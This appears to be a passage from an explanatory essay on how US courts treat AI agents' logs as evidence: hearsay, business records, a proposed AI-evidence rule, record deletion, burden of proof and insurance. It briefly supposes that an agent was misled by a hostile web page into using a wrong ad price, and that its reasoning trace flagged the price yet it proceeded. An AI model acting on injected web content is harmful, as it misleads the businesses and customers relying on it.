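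Courts have rejected weak certificates. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, examines 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed authenticating evidence by describing the system that produced it. The courts found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in 12 cases. In the other seven, they excluded it or held that it should have been excluded. In one case, the certificate for a set of spreadsheets of encrypted messages did nothing to establish their origin or reliability. In another, the certificates for data on a UPS truck's movements did not address whether the system was accurate. The sample is small and includes only disputes that reached a written opinion, so it does not show how often courts reject logs in general.

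The rule against hearsay may also keep parts of the log out of evidence. Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial and offered to prove that its content is true. Under Rule 801, only a person can make a "statement", so Dana's typed request and Lee's written comments can be hearsay, but an automatic entry such as the time of a tool call generally is not.

Birch may still use them under the exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information, at or near the time. Birch must also have kept the record in the course of its regular business and made such records routinely. The other side can still have it excluded by showing that it is untrustworthy. Alder has an easier route, because the rules do not treat an employee's statement about their work as hearsay when an opponent uses it against the employer.

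Rule 803(7) also lets a party use a missing entry as evidence that something did not happen, if the business regularly recorded such things and the circumstances do not suggest that the record is untrustworthy. Alder could point to the absence of a grant in its approval system to argue that Lee never approved an ad, and Birch could answer that the system was down that afternoon.

If the log is too long to examine in court, Rule 1006 allows a summary or chart, and the timeline of a suspected account theft could qualify. Birch would have to let the other side inspect the original entries, including those left out of the timeline.

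The jury may still disbelieve the log. A matching entry in Meta's history would probably persuade them more than an intact hash chain, because Birch did not write that entry.

### AI-generated explanations in court

The rules are less clear when someone asks an AI model to interpret the evidence. Suppose Dana testifies that a chatbot analyzed the log and attributed the wrong price to a hostile web page. According to the abstract of a forthcoming article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, no current US rule squarely prevents a non-expert from giving such testimony (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). Bellin considers the existing rules mostly adequate otherwise, because experts must already show that the AI tools they rely on are reliable.

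A committee of the federal courts has tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707. Under its May 2026 revision, AI output offered without an expert witness would have to meet roughly the same reliability tests as expert testimony, if those tests would apply to a witness giving the same evidence. The party offering it would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced the output. The rule would cover the chatbot's conclusion about the hostile page, but it should not cover a plain record that the agent set a $200 budget, because an ordinary witness could testify to that.

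National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that some critics of the earlier version feared stricter tests for routine evidence such as location data and security footage, while others pointed out that the rule would not help when a party denied having used AI. Some also worried about the cost of experts for parties with little money. The courts' senior rules committee sent the proposal back for more work in June, and it cannot take effect before December 2029. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. For now, Birch should have a human expert present any AI analysis of its logs.

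### The temptation to keep fewer records

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other. Alder's lawyers might ask for blocked attempts, rejected drafts and reasoning traces, and find a trace in which the model wrote that the price looked wrong. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise Birch not to keep these records.

US procedure only partly discourages this. Unless a law requires a particular record, courts generally don't penalise a company for never creating it, or for deleting it on a normal schedule before the company could foresee a lawsuit. Once Birch can foresee one, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies. A court can act if Birch loses electronic records because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve them, and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harms Alder's case, the court can order measures to repair the harm. The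 court must find that Birch intended to deprive Alder of the records before it can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to Birch (an adverse inference) or decide the case against Birch.

Keeping few records is still a poor strategy in most disputes, because Birch cannot delete the records other parties keep. Meta's history would show a budget of 2,000 dollars, but Birch might have deleted the only message in which Alder asked for it. Rule 1004 also lets Alder prove the content of an original in other ways, such as with a screenshot, if Birch controls the original and fails to produce it after learning that its content would be at issue in the trial.

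Under Rule 803(7), a missing approval record can be used against an agency that normally keeps such records, but not against one that never does. Court rules alone therefore don't consistently reward good record-keeping. Clients can correct this by requiring specific records in their contracts and refusing to pay for ads that lack them.

### Who should bear the uncertainty

The person making a claim normally has to prove it, so the defendant tends to benefit when no surviving record shows what happened. This is reasonable when neither side could have kept better evidence. It is much less fair to a shopper who has no access to the agent's log, and it rewards a business for not keeping one.

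English law sometimes lets a claimant succeed by proving that a breach contributed significantly to the harm, without proving that the harm would not have happened otherwise. The taskforce's final statement discusses this principle, called "material contribution", according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). The principle can help when several causes combined, but the claimant still has to prove the breach.

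The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, goes further for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defendant fails to obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume the product was defective, though the defendant can rebut this. The directive covers harm such as injury and damaged property but not purely financial loss, so it would rarely help somebody who bought a table because of a misleading ad.

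A similar principle would suit advertising contracts. The party that chose what to record, and could easily have recorded the missing fact, should bear the loss when it is missing. Alder and Birch could agree that Birch refunds the cost of any ad for which it cannot produce a matching grant within ten working days. The clause should exempt records that Alder controls, since it would be unfair to charge Birch if the only copy was in Alder's approval system and Alder had lost it.

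Such a clause decides who pays but does not establish what happened. If a grant is missing because a server failed, the audit report should still call the ad undecidable, even though Birch refunds the money. Lee and Dana should not bear the cost, because they did not design the logging and cannot insure themselves against its failures.

### What insurers want to know

Businesses may try to pass some of this risk to insurers, but standard policies may no longer cover it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude claims arising from generative AI. One applies only to cover for "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation or copyright infringement in an ad. An agency whose agents write ads should check whether its insurer added this clause at the last renewal.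 Other insurers now sell cover specifically for AI errors. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that do not perform as they should.

An insurer can ask for better records before it sells a policy, which gives it more influence over record-keeping than a court that sees the log after the damage. But insurers mostly want to avoid paying claims, and their requests may do little to protect an approver or a customer whose losses the policy excludes.

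Birch also needs to answer those questions accurately. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because its customer, International Control Services, had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The company agreed to the cancellation. If Birch writes on an application that a person approves every ad, but its records contain only Dana's clicks in a chat window, its insurer could make the same argument when Birch files a claim.
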